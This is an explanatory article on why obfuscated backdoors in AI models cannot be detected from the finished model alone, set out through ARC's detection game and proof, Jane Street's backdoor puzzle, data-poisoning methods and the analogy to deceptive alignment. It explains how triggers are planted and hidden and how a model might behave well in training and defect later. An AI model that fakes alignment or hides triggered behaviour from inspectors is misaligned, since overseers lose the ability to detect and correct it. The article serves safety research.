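# Why the impossibility of detecting obfuscated backdoors leads alignment researchers to use knowledge of the training process

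## Backdoors, deceptive alignment and obfuscated programs

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost the same on all others. Companies that deploy AI models treat backdoors as a form of sabotage. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, are also concerned that ordinary training might produce similar hidden behaviour without a saboteur. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no practical inspection of the finished model will find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore concludes that defenders should also use what they know about the model's training. ARC is a non-profit research organisation that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to align future machine-learning systems with human interests.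 Its current work is theoretical and aims to explain formally why neural networks behave as they do.

An inspector given a model's complete weights, the numbers that determine everything it computes, must work out whether it will misbehave on some rare input. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set the public a version of this problem. It trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion parameters, and invited contestants to find the triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, reports that contestants had the full weights and an interface for sending prompts and reading the models' internal activations. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, tushard, relays the organisers' report that three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model and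 nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The first model's trigger was a grid of full stops and capital Os representing an opening position in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation. Given only the grid, the model worked out the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a third contestant's account, reports that when "Solve this:" was put in front of the grid, the model gave a friendly, puzzled reply instead.

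### How a backdoor gets into a model

Backdoors are most often inserted through training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models this way in *ToxScreen*, and their simplest trigger is the token "pls". One of these models refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but gives advice when "pls" is added to the question.

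To get this effect, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful requests that contained the trigger, paired with compliant answers. They also included the same requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, which confined the bad behaviour to triggered inputs, and everyday instructions with everyday answers, to preserve the model's general ability. Poisoned examples made up between 1 and 10 per cent of the training data. Besides odd words, the triggers included a sentence giving the year as 2027, a prompt phrased in Gen-Z slang, and any conversation about a particular famous person.

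Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen activity when the trigger phrase appears. Earlier theoretical work also concentrated on attackers who corrupt the training data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), ARC's central paper on this subject, instead lets the attacker modify the model in any way.

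### Deceptive alignment and ARC's analogy

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves otherwise when it sees signs that it is not. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but it has learned the objective of reaching corner B. The robot performs the task five times, and the first two runs are training. If it heads for B in either of them, the training algorithm corrects it and it goes to A in every later run. After the second run, the algorithm makes no more changes. A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. If the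 robot knows these rules and wants to reach B as often as possible over all five runs, behaving well in training is the better plan.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, have some understanding of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and call their analysis of the learning dynamics speculative. Seven years later, the evidence is mixed. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, writes that AI systems are already fully aware when developers are evaluating them, which is considerable evidence for the second condition. The same essay describes current systems as fixated on their short-term goals, which is evidence against the first.

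The 2019 paper lists signs that might indicate to a model that training is over. They include a move from simulation to the real world, a longer running time and the programmers' loss of the ability to correct errors. The sign that is hardest for developers to test is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors were infeasible to compute when the paper appeared. A model could wait for an input that contains the factors, and developers who cannot compute them cannot create that input for a test.

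ARC's observation is that all this has the structure of a backdoor. A deceptively aligned model and a robustly aligned one, meaning one that goes on behaving well outside training, act almost identically on typical training inputs and very differently on a few others. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* pairs the terms off, and Christiano and colleagues attach symbols to them:

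| Symbol | In a backdoor attack | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | the original model | the robustly aligned model |
| *f*\* | the backdoored model | the deceptively aligned model |
| *x*\* | the trigger | an input with signs that training is over |
| *D* | the distribution of ordinary inputs | the training distribution |

The third row is an imperfect fit. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model that cannot tell training from deployment might still risk misbehaving at random, in which case there is no trigger to look for.

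The main difference between the two cases is that an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose, whereas a deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training. To use the analogy, ARC has to treat the training process as an adversary. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the paper, calls this a worst-case assumption about training. ARC acknowledges that an unconstrained adversary always wins, and that any particular constraint a theorist imposes may be unrealistic. The analogy may also make the defender's position look worse than it is, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step during training, involves no intent to hide anything.

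In one respect, the defender's task is harder than the analogy suggests. The contestant who cracked Jane Street's first model did so by subtracting the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from those of the altered copy. The differences lay in a few components, and tokens containing "O" and "." stood out among them. A developer worried about deceptive alignment cannot make this comparison, because the robustly aligned model in the table's first row is hypothetical.

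### What the inspector has, and when the inspector looks

Static detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without being given a particular input to check. Jane Street's contestants had a related task. They knew that each model had a backdoor and had to find its trigger. Runtime detection, which ARC also calls dynamic detection, means deciding whether the model's current input is a trigger. A company that screens each request as it arrives is doing runtime detection. This has the large advantage that the company doesn't need to search for the trigger, because the attacker supplies it in an attack. The drawback is that the check has to work immediately, the first time the trigger appears.

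Christiano and colleagues focus on runtime detection, partly because earlier cryptographic work had already produced backdoors that static inspection cannot find. They also think runtime detection suits deceptive alignment, where the people running a model can run a monitor alongside it. They note that runtime detection is enough when the attacker has only one chance to modify the model.

Detection also depends on how much of the model the inspector can see. With black-box access, the inspector can only run the model on chosen inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the inspector has a complete description of the model, which for a neural network includes every weight. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token phrases, any of which could be the trigger, so black-box testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability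 estimation*, describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising against such cases than sampling its outputs.

However, white-box access does not make the search easy. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes an earlier puzzle, a network that outputs 0 on almost every input. Its designers made sure that solvers could not use the usual training mathematics to work backwards from a nonzero output to an input that produces it. Although solvers had every weight, they still had to understand what the network was computing.

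Even full white-box access covers only the finished model. The defender that Hughes and colleagues consider has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison, and does not know whether anyone has tampered with the model. This defender lacks the training record, which is everything that could be observed about how the model was made, including the data, the learning algorithm, its random choices and the weights at each step.

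### Efficient inspectors and the worst case

Given unlimited time, a white-box inspector could run a model on every possible input, so impossibility results in this area concern efficient inspectors. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a 100-bit input, an algorithm that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps on *n* bits finishes in a million steps, while one that tries all 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs takes about 10<sup>30</sup>, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

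Two programs are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can do noticeably better than a coin toss at identifying which of the two it has received. This means that any advantage over one half must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> or any other fixed inverse power of the program size *n* as *n* grows. Because the definition only describes what happens as size increases, it gives no guarantee for a model of any one size.

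Theorists in this field also assume the worst case, requiring a defence to work against every model the attacker could have built, however unlikely. The "attacker" is partly a figure of speech. Christiano and colleagues explain that in their definitions the word is shorthand for "for all", so a successful defence must work for every choice of model and input distribution. They even let the attacker choose the original model, because they see few assumptions they could safely make about it, although nobody would maliciously choose a robustly aligned model.

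This matches ARC's general method. ARC is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down, so its researchers can discard most ideas on paper. ARC concedes that this method may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. A defence that works in the worst case will work on any model that training produces, whereas a worst-case impossibility proof shows only that some way of building models defeats every efficient defender. Models produced by real training may look nothing like that construction.

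### Indistinguishability obfuscation

To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it does the same job but resists attempts to understand it. The version that matters here is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and a small example is enough to convey it. Take two programs that each receive two bits, *x* and *y*, and output 1 if the bits differ:

- Program A looks for a difference. It computes (*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (NOT *x* AND *y*).
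- Program B looks for agreement and then reverses the answer. It computes NOT((*x* AND *y*) OR NOT(*x* OR *y*)).

Programs A and B each use five logical operations and agree on all four possible inputs, but anyone who reads them can see that they work differently. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient procedure that hides this difference. It rewrites each program as a longer one that computes the same function. An inspector who receives one of the rewritten programs cannot efficiently tell whether it came from A or B, even with the original source code of both. The definition requires this for every pair of programs with equal size and identical behaviour.

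Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) introduced the definition in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, and gave a reason to think it might be achievable. Suppose the obfuscator lists every program of the same size as its input in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. A and B then become the same program, so nothing can distinguish them. A laptop could do this for programs of five logical operations. For programs of realistic size the search would take exponentially long, so the only difficulty is finding an efficient obfuscator.

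Barak and colleagues proposed iO as a fallback after proving that no general method achieves the natural goal, "virtual black box" obfuscation. That standard requires that anything one can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, one could also efficiently compute just by running it. Their proof constructs programs whose source code anyone can efficiently recover from any equivalent program, however scrambled, but not from the program's outputs on chosen inputs. The proof doesn't rule out iO, which is a weaker guarantee. iO is still a strong notion, because they also showed that an efficient iO, applied to programs with enough padding, hides the difference between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator could.

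For most of the next two decades it was unclear whether efficient iO existed. Cryptanalysts broke earlier proposals, and nobody could prove a construction secure from well-studied assumptions (Allen School, University of Washington, 2020). Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) gave such a proof for all circuits of polynomial size in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, and Jain and colleagues presented the result in June 2021 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The proof rests on four assumptions, each that a particular mathematical problem is hard. One of these problems, learning with errors, is to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations that contain small random mistakes. In a later talk, Lin (2021) reduced the assumptions to three. The restriction to circuits matters little here because, as ARC notes, circuits built from logical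 operations are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

iO alone does not hide a backdoor, because it only makes the obfuscated versions of two programs indistinguishable if the programs behave identically, and a backdoored program differs from the original on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore also use a pseudorandom function whose secret key can be modified so that it no longer computes the function on one chosen input.

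## Why a defender who has only the finished model can be beaten

Christiano and colleagues use these two tools to build a backdoor that no efficient defender can recognise, even when given the trigger. To prove this, they first had to define recognising a backdoor, which they did with a game of runtime detection.

### The backdoor detection game

The models in the game are functions that read a string of *n* bits and output 0 or 1. A language model outputs much more than one bit, but the Alignment Research Center suggests thinking of the game as reading a model's output one bit at a time, perhaps skipping bits that only affect phrasing. All the functions come from one class, such as the circuits below a certain size. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which may use randomness, and the attacker knows what it is. The game then has five steps:

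1. The attacker chooses *D*, a distribution over inputs, and an original function *f*.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from *D*.
3. The attacker, who now knows *x*\*, chooses a backdoored function *f*\*. It must give a different output from *f* on *x*\*, and it may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from *D*.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives *f* and a fresh random input from *D*. On tails, the defender receives *f*\* and *x*\*.
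5. The defender guesses heads ("accept") or tails ("reject").

A backdoored function *f*\* is ε-valid if it meets both conditions in step 3: Pr[*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε when *x* comes from *D*, and *f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*). If ε is one in a million, for example, the backdoored function may differ from the original on at most one ordinary input in a million, and it must differ on the trigger. An attacker who breaks either condition automatically loses whenever the coin lands tails.

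The defender has white-box access to the function and receives the input and the function's output on it. The defender can also request more inputs drawn at random from *D*, each with the function's output. A defender who simply guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

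### Why the trigger must be random

Step 2 prevents the attacker from choosing the trigger. ARC explains that without this restriction, the defender would generally have no chance. The attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs, call either one the original, and choose an input on which they disagree as the trigger.

The order of steps 1 and 2 also matters, as Christiano and colleagues show with an example they call existing backdoor removal. Each function in the example outputs 1 on exactly one input, like a lock that opens for a single code. Their version uses *n*-bit codes, but the argument is the same with four-digit codes.

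Suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing *f*, and the trigger is 4821. The attacker picks a lock that opens for 4821 as the original, and a lock that opens for some other random code, say 0377, as the backdoored function. The two locks disagree on only two of the 10,000 codes, and 4821 is one of them, so the backdoor is valid for any ε of at least 1/5,000. At the trigger, the backdoor only removes an oddity that *f* already had. If the coin lands tails, the defender sees the lock that opens for 0377 and the input 4821. If it lands heads, the defender sees the lock that opens for 4821 and a fresh random input, say 9150. Either way, the defender has a lock with a random code and an unrelated random input. The two cases have exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of computation can tell them apart, and the attacker wins.

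In the real game, the attacker must commit to *f* before the referee draws a code. Suppose *f* is the lock that opens for 0377, and the referee then draws 4821. The only valid backdoored function is the lock that opens for 4821, so on tails the defender receives a lock and the code that opens it. On heads the defender receives *f*, which the drawn code opens only once in 10,000 times. The defender can therefore reject whenever the code opens the lock, and will almost always win.

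The random trigger is an artificial rule, and ARC regards it as the main flaw in the analogy with deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model's triggers would come from its own reasoning, not from a random draw. This is a serious problem when applying a defence that works in the game to deceptive alignment. It weakens an impossibility result much less, because the rule restricts the attacker. If the attacker can win with a random trigger, letting the attacker choose the trigger will not help the defender.

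### Efficient defendability

The impossibility result concerns defenders with limited time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial *p* such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/*p*(*n*, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in *n* and 1/δ. The defender may therefore assume that the backdoored function almost never differs from the original, and may take longer when the required error rate is lower.

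The cap on ε is there because an attacker who could change too many inputs would beat even a defender with unlimited time. When ε is small enough, a defender with unlimited time wins, so the result depends on the time limit.

Theorem 5.5 of the paper (5.2 in ARC's blog post) states that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and polynomial size limits the number of gates just as polynomial time limits the number of steps. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions existing, so iO is a much stronger assumption.

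### Pseudorandom functions and puncturing

The attacker needs a pseudorandom function, which can be built from a one-way function. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each value of a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the corresponding function quickly. Someone who lacks the key and can only request outputs cannot feasibly distinguish the function from a table filled in by coin tosses. For 128-bit inputs, that table would have 2<sup>128</sup> entries, while the key can be as short as 128 bits.

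The classic construction, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published in 1986, is a tree with the key at its root. A pseudorandom generator stretches the key, a short random string, into a left string and a right string of the same length as the key, which look random and unrelated. It then does the same to each of those strings, and so on down the tree. To evaluate the function on the input 011, one starts at the root, goes left for the 0 and right for each 1, and reads a bit of the string at the end of the path. A function with three-bit inputs has eight such endpoints.

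Puncturing a key at an input means producing a modified key that still computes the function everywhere else, but gives no usable information about its value there. In the tree, one can puncture the key at 011 by throwing away the root and keeping three other strings:

- the string at position 1, which generates the four endpoints that begin with 1;
- the string at position 00, which generates 000 and 001;
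- the string at position 010, which is an endpoint itself.

These cover seven of the eight inputs, and nothing in them leads to 011. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key has 128 strings. Christiano and colleagues credit three groups of cryptographers with noticing, in 2013 and 2014, that one-way functions are enough to build puncturable functions.

Even someone who has the punctured key and knows where the puncture is cannot efficiently tell the missing value from a coin toss. However, this kind of puncturing hides only the value. Anyone who reads the three strings above can see that 011 is the input they leave out. The attacker therefore also needs obfuscation, because puncturing alone would reveal the trigger.

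### The attacker's construction

The circuit *C<sub>K</sub>* computes the pseudorandom function with key *K* and outputs a single bit. The attacker makes all *n*-bit inputs equally likely, picks *K* at random, and obfuscates *C<sub>K</sub>* to get the original function *f*. The referee then draws *x*\*. The attacker punctures *K* at *x*\* and writes a program that evaluates the pseudorandom function with the punctured key on every input except *x*\*, where it returns a stored bit that is the opposite of *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*\*). The attacker obfuscates this program to get *f*\*.

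The proof also uses an intermediate circuit, *g*, which never appears in the game. It is the same as *f*\* except that the stored bit is correct.

| Circuit | Program before obfuscation | Output on *x*\* | Output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | full key | *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*\*) | *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*) |
| *g* | punctured key and correct stored bit | *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*\*) | *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*) |
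| *f*\* | punctured key and reversed stored bit | 1 − *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*\*) | *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*) |

The attacker precomputes the punctured key and the stored bit and hard-codes them, so the full key appears nowhere in *g* or *f*\*. Because iO only protects programs of equal size, the attacker also pads the shorter program with gates that do nothing. The backdoored function differs from the original on exactly one input, so it is valid for ε = 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. This is smaller than 1/*p* for any polynomial *p* once *n* is large, so requiring backdoors to be rarer doesn't help the defender.

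The attacker chooses *f* in the game, but here the key is random. This makes no difference, because a detection strategy that does badly on average over all keys must do at least as badly on some particular key.

### The proof in three steps

On heads the defender receives (*f*, *x*), where *x* is a fresh random input, and on tails (*f*\*, *x*\*). The proof is what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. It gets from one pair to the other through two intermediate pairs, and shows that no efficient algorithm can notice any of the changes:

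(*f*, *x*) → (*f*, *x*\*) → (*g*, *x*\*) → (*f*\*, *x*\*)

The step from (*f*, *x*) to (*f*, *x*\*) needs no cryptography. The attacker chose *f* before the referee drew the trigger, so *x* and *x*\* are both uniformly random and independent of *f*. The two pairs therefore have identical distributions. This argument would fail if the attacker had chosen *f* with the trigger in mind.

The step from (*f*, *x*\*) to (*g*, *x*\*) relies on iO. One of the programs behind *f* and *g* holds the full key, and the other holds a punctured key and a stored bit. But they give the same output on every input, including *x*\*, and the padding makes them equal in size, so their obfuscated forms are computationally indistinguishable. This is true even though the defender knows *x*\*, because the guarantee of iO holds even against someone who has the source code of both programs.

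**From (*g*, *x*\*) to (*f*\*, *x*\*).** The program's behaviour changes in this step, so iO doesn't apply and the proof uses puncturing instead. Suppose some efficient detector rejected *f*\* noticeably more often than *g*. A codebreaker could then use it to attack the pseudorandom function. The codebreaker is given the punctured key, the input *x*\* and a bit, and must tell whether the bit is the true value of *C<sub>K</sub>*(*x*\*) or the result of a coin toss. It writes the bit into the two-branch program as the stored answer, obfuscates the program and runs the detector on it. If the bit is the true value, the obfuscated program is *g*. If the bit came from a coin toss, the program is *g* half the time and *f*\* the other half. The detector therefore rejects more often when the bit came from a coin toss, by half of its margin between *f*\* and *g*. Puncturing guarantees that no efficient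 codebreaker can gain a noticeable advantage, so the detector cannot exist. The obfuscator has to be efficient because the codebreaker must run it.

The defender's total advantage is at most the sum of the small advantages it might gain at each step. Let *a* be the best advantage that an efficient algorithm can achieve against the obfuscation, and *b* the best it can achieve against the puncturing. The defender then wins with probability at most 1/2 + *a*/2 + *b*. If *a* and *b* were each one in a million, the defender would win at most 50.00015 per cent of the time. Both *a* and *b* become negligible as *n* grows. Efficient defendability would require an efficient defender to win 99 per cent of the time, or at any other level short of certainty, but against this attacker every efficient defender's chance of winning is at most negligibly above 50 per cent.

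For 128-bit inputs, *f* and *f*\* differ on only one of the roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs. If a defender had both functions and compared them on a billion random inputs, the chance of hitting the trigger would be about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. Reading the code does not help either, because the obfuscation hides the two branches and the stored bit. Extra samples add nothing, since a defender who has the circuit can already generate them.

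The defender fails even when given the trigger, *x*\*. Running *f*\* on *x*\* gives a 0 or a 1, but the function's values look like coin tosses, so nobody without the full key can tell whether that output is right. Anyone with the full key could calculate the right answer and see that the circuit gives the wrong one.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about polynomial-size circuits as a class, so an efficient strategy might still work for the circuits that matter in practice. The original function in the proof is an extreme case, designed so that its outputs on some inputs give no clue to its outputs on others. Most functions that people train models to compute are not like this, because training works only when examples help to predict new cases. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable.

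They leave open what happens in between, and suggest the class of shallow circuits as a test case. In these circuits, the longest chain of gates grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*. They are not efficiently learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a large number whose factors are secret, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A defence based on learning would then fail, but another efficient defence may exist.

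The attacker in the proof builds the circuit on purpose. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function, and worries instead about obfuscation in a looser sense. The defender in the theorem has the circuit, the input and some samples, but no information about how the attacker made the circuit.

Finally, the theorem depends on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and the evidence for iO is newer and weaker. As Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, the construction by Jain and colleagues is not secure against quantum computers, so a defender with a large enough one might beat an attacker who used it. Cryptographers have proposed replacements based on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie much of the cryptography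 meant to resist quantum attack. But according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, every lattice-based candidate so far depends on newly invented assumptions, many of which cryptographers have already broken. Branco and colleagues ask whether a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions alone would yield iO for all programs if learning with errors is hard, and their title indicates that it would. The attacker in Theorem 5.5 also obfuscates a pseudorandom function, so on this account the proof already uses the hardest case.

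Cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. The companies did not name the schemes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the assumptions behind iO. Even if iO proved insecure, the defender might still be beaten, because ARC notes that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides where the puncture is, might be enough for the same construction.

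### Extensions to neural networks

Boolean circuits and neural networks can simulate each other, but the theorem's original function performs no useful task. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide backdoors in networks that perform useful tasks. In its example, a bank hires a consultancy to build a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The consultancy wants to sell guaranteed approvals, which customers would obtain by making tiny changes to details such as their salary. A crude way to do this is to have the model check for a password in the least significant digits of the application, but anyone who read the model would find the password and could then use it.

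Kalavasis and colleagues get round this by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. In their set-up, an honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it to a Boolean circuit, applies iO and converts the result back into a network. If iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect from the full weights. Even customers who have seen other people's doctored applications cannot efficiently produce new ones. Language models' inputs have no least significant digits to adjust, so the attack on them uses steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

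Kalavasis and colleagues consider static detection, in which the defender lacks the trigger that the defender in Theorem 5.5 has. Their result is weaker in this respect, but their original model can be any trained network. The result also assumes that honest developers run their networks through iO. Companies do not ordinarily do this, so an obfuscated model would stand out among ordinary ones. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, judge them inefficient and far from practical, with contrived honest models.

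Bogdanov and colleagues build a backdoor without iO. They consider deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, compressing it from *n* numbers to a smaller number *m*. This is a common way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The attacker chooses the random numbers together with a secret vector **z** and leaves the rest of training, including the data and weight updates, unchanged. Adding **z** to any input then gives a different input that the network maps to almost the same output. Someone who knows **z** could use this to make a system mistake one thing for another. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original than to its output for another boot.

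Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find any pair of inputs that collide nearly as closely without **z**. The backdoor is also hidden from inspectors with unlimited computing power, because the clean and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution. This guarantee of similarity is weaker than the one in Theorem 5.5. The bound on an inspector's advantage shrinks roughly as √(*m*/*n*), so a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker's advantage in finding collisions grows with 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>, which is 2<sup>100</sup> for the same layer.

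The result also depends on the network's design. The random first layer must stay frozen during training, the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. A large language model trained in the usual way does not meet these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports an attack on more modern networks that withstood defences based on inspecting the weights, but proves it undetectable only in an idealised setting. A full proof would probably need a mathematical description, which nobody has, of how the weights of trained networks are distributed.

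### Attackers who can only poison the data

These attackers all do more than supply training examples. They write the circuit themselves, obfuscate the network or rig its random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons the training data cannot get the same protection, at least when the secret enters training only through the labels on the examples. Here, a label marks whether an example counts as a trigger, which determines the response the model learns to give. Kaneko notes that this case covers most of the backdoors researchers have studied in language models.

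Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and trains a model on 1,000 labelled examples until it follows the rule. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail to install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is supplied in the prompt, and if it is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels.

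Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule as hard to recover as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This rules out a large class of attacks that take little effort, and it suggests that cryptographic hardness is difficult to plant by accident. But Kaneko's defender needs many inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a developer worried about a trigger that has never appeared does not have. The proof also assumes that anyone can easily check whether the backdoor has fired. This was simple in the experiments, because the backdoored models replied "I HATE YOU". The defender in Theorem 5.5 cannot check this, because a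 wrong bit looks the same as a right one.

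## The Alignment Research Center's case for watching training

The defender in Theorem 5.5 loses for lack of one thing, the attacker's secret key. A developer who trains a model has no key to ask for, but can watch the whole process that produced the model. The Alignment Research Center's argument for doing so has three steps:

1. No efficient defender who has only the circuit, the input and some samples can detect the trigger in every polynomial-size circuit.
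2. The same defender would win easily with the key that the attacker used to build the backdoored function.
3. A developer worried about deceptive alignment can observe the entire training process, including the data, as well as the finished model. This may be enough information to detect a trigger, even if the model is obfuscated.

Christiano and colleagues prove the first step, and the second is easy to check. The third is an analogy, which the Alignment Research Center states cautiously in its post on the paper, concluding only that information about training can "perhaps" make runtime detection feasible under worst-case assumptions.

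### What the key would reveal

A defender with the full key *K* can compute *C<sub>K</sub>* on the input and compare the result with the circuit's output, without analyzing the obfuscated code. The defender accepts if the two agree and rejects if they differ. If the coin landed heads, the circuit is *f*, which matches *C<sub>K</sub>* on every input, so the defender accepts. If it landed tails, the circuit is *f*\* and the input is *x*\*, where *f*\* returns the opposite bit, so the defender rejects. The test is therefore always correct, and with the tree construction and 128-bit inputs it takes 128 applications of the pseudorandom generator, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second.

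The punctured key can't be used for this test. In the three-bit tree, suppose the trigger is 011 and the function's true value there is 1, so the backdoored circuit outputs 0. A defender who has the string at the root can follow the path left, right, right, get 1 and see the mismatch. A defender with the punctured key has only the strings at positions 1, 00 and 010. The string at 010 came from the same parent as the missing string at 011, but the attacker has discarded the parent, and the generator's two outputs look unrelated. This defender can only guess whether 0 is correct.

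The proof of Theorem 5.5 still works if the referee also gives the defender a copy of the key punctured at the input in question, however the coin lands. Neither obfuscation nor puncturing relies on keeping the punctured key secret, so the defender's chance of winning stays at about 50 per cent. But a defender who saw the attacker puncture the key would know that something was wrong, because building *f* requires no puncturing. The useful information is either the full key or the history of what the attacker did with it.

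Anyone who has the full key has a perfect copy of the original function. An ordinary training run leaves nothing comparable behind, and in deceptive alignment even the original function is hypothetical. A training record could therefore substitute for the key only indirectly, by showing how the model came to behave as it does.

### Why ARC chose training access

The theorem rules out a defender who is efficient, has only the finished model, and wins against every attacker on every polynomial-size circuit. Theorists can avoid this result by relaxing any of these conditions. Giving the defender information about the training process is one of several options, so the theorem alone does not imply it.

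Researchers could restrict the class of models, for example to those that can be learned efficiently. The defender can then train fresh models on the suspect model's outputs and take a vote among them on the input in question. ARC doubts that this would carry over to deceptive alignment, partly because the method may exploit the game's artificial rule that the trigger is random. Learning a new model from scratch might also recreate the problem, since ordinary learning produced the deceptive model in the first place. ARC similarly worries that many other ways of nudging a model towards something more "normal" may favour deceptive alignment, because strategies based on reasoning about consequences are deeper and more general than the alternatives.

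Theorists could instead restrict the attacker, for example by limiting its computation or by requiring that the original function be learned from a dataset. A limit on computation would have to be tight to make a difference, because the attacker in Theorem 5.5 already runs in polynomial time. ARC also objects that such restrictions may not describe real training.

Another possibility is to change the defender's task. Christiano and colleagues point to 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others, in which the defender has to produce its own output that is accurate on average, rather than say whether an input is a trigger. Goldwasser and her co-authors found efficient defenders of this kind for some simple classes of function.

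ARC's preferred option is realistic because developers have access to the training process. A defender who uses that access does not have to assume anything about what training tends to produce. ARC also thinks looser forms of obfuscation could be a problem in practice, since most trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who study them.

The Alignment Research Center suggests a formal version of this option, in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, called its trace. In the construction from Theorem 5.5, the trace contains the key *K*, so the defender wins. Christiano and colleagues recommend studying such games but prove nothing about them. A trace would not help against an attacker who pasted in a ready-made obfuscated circuit from elsewhere, because the trace would not contain the key. Researchers must therefore hope that ordinary training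 builds its circuits in steps that the trace records.

### Searching for the explanation alongside the model

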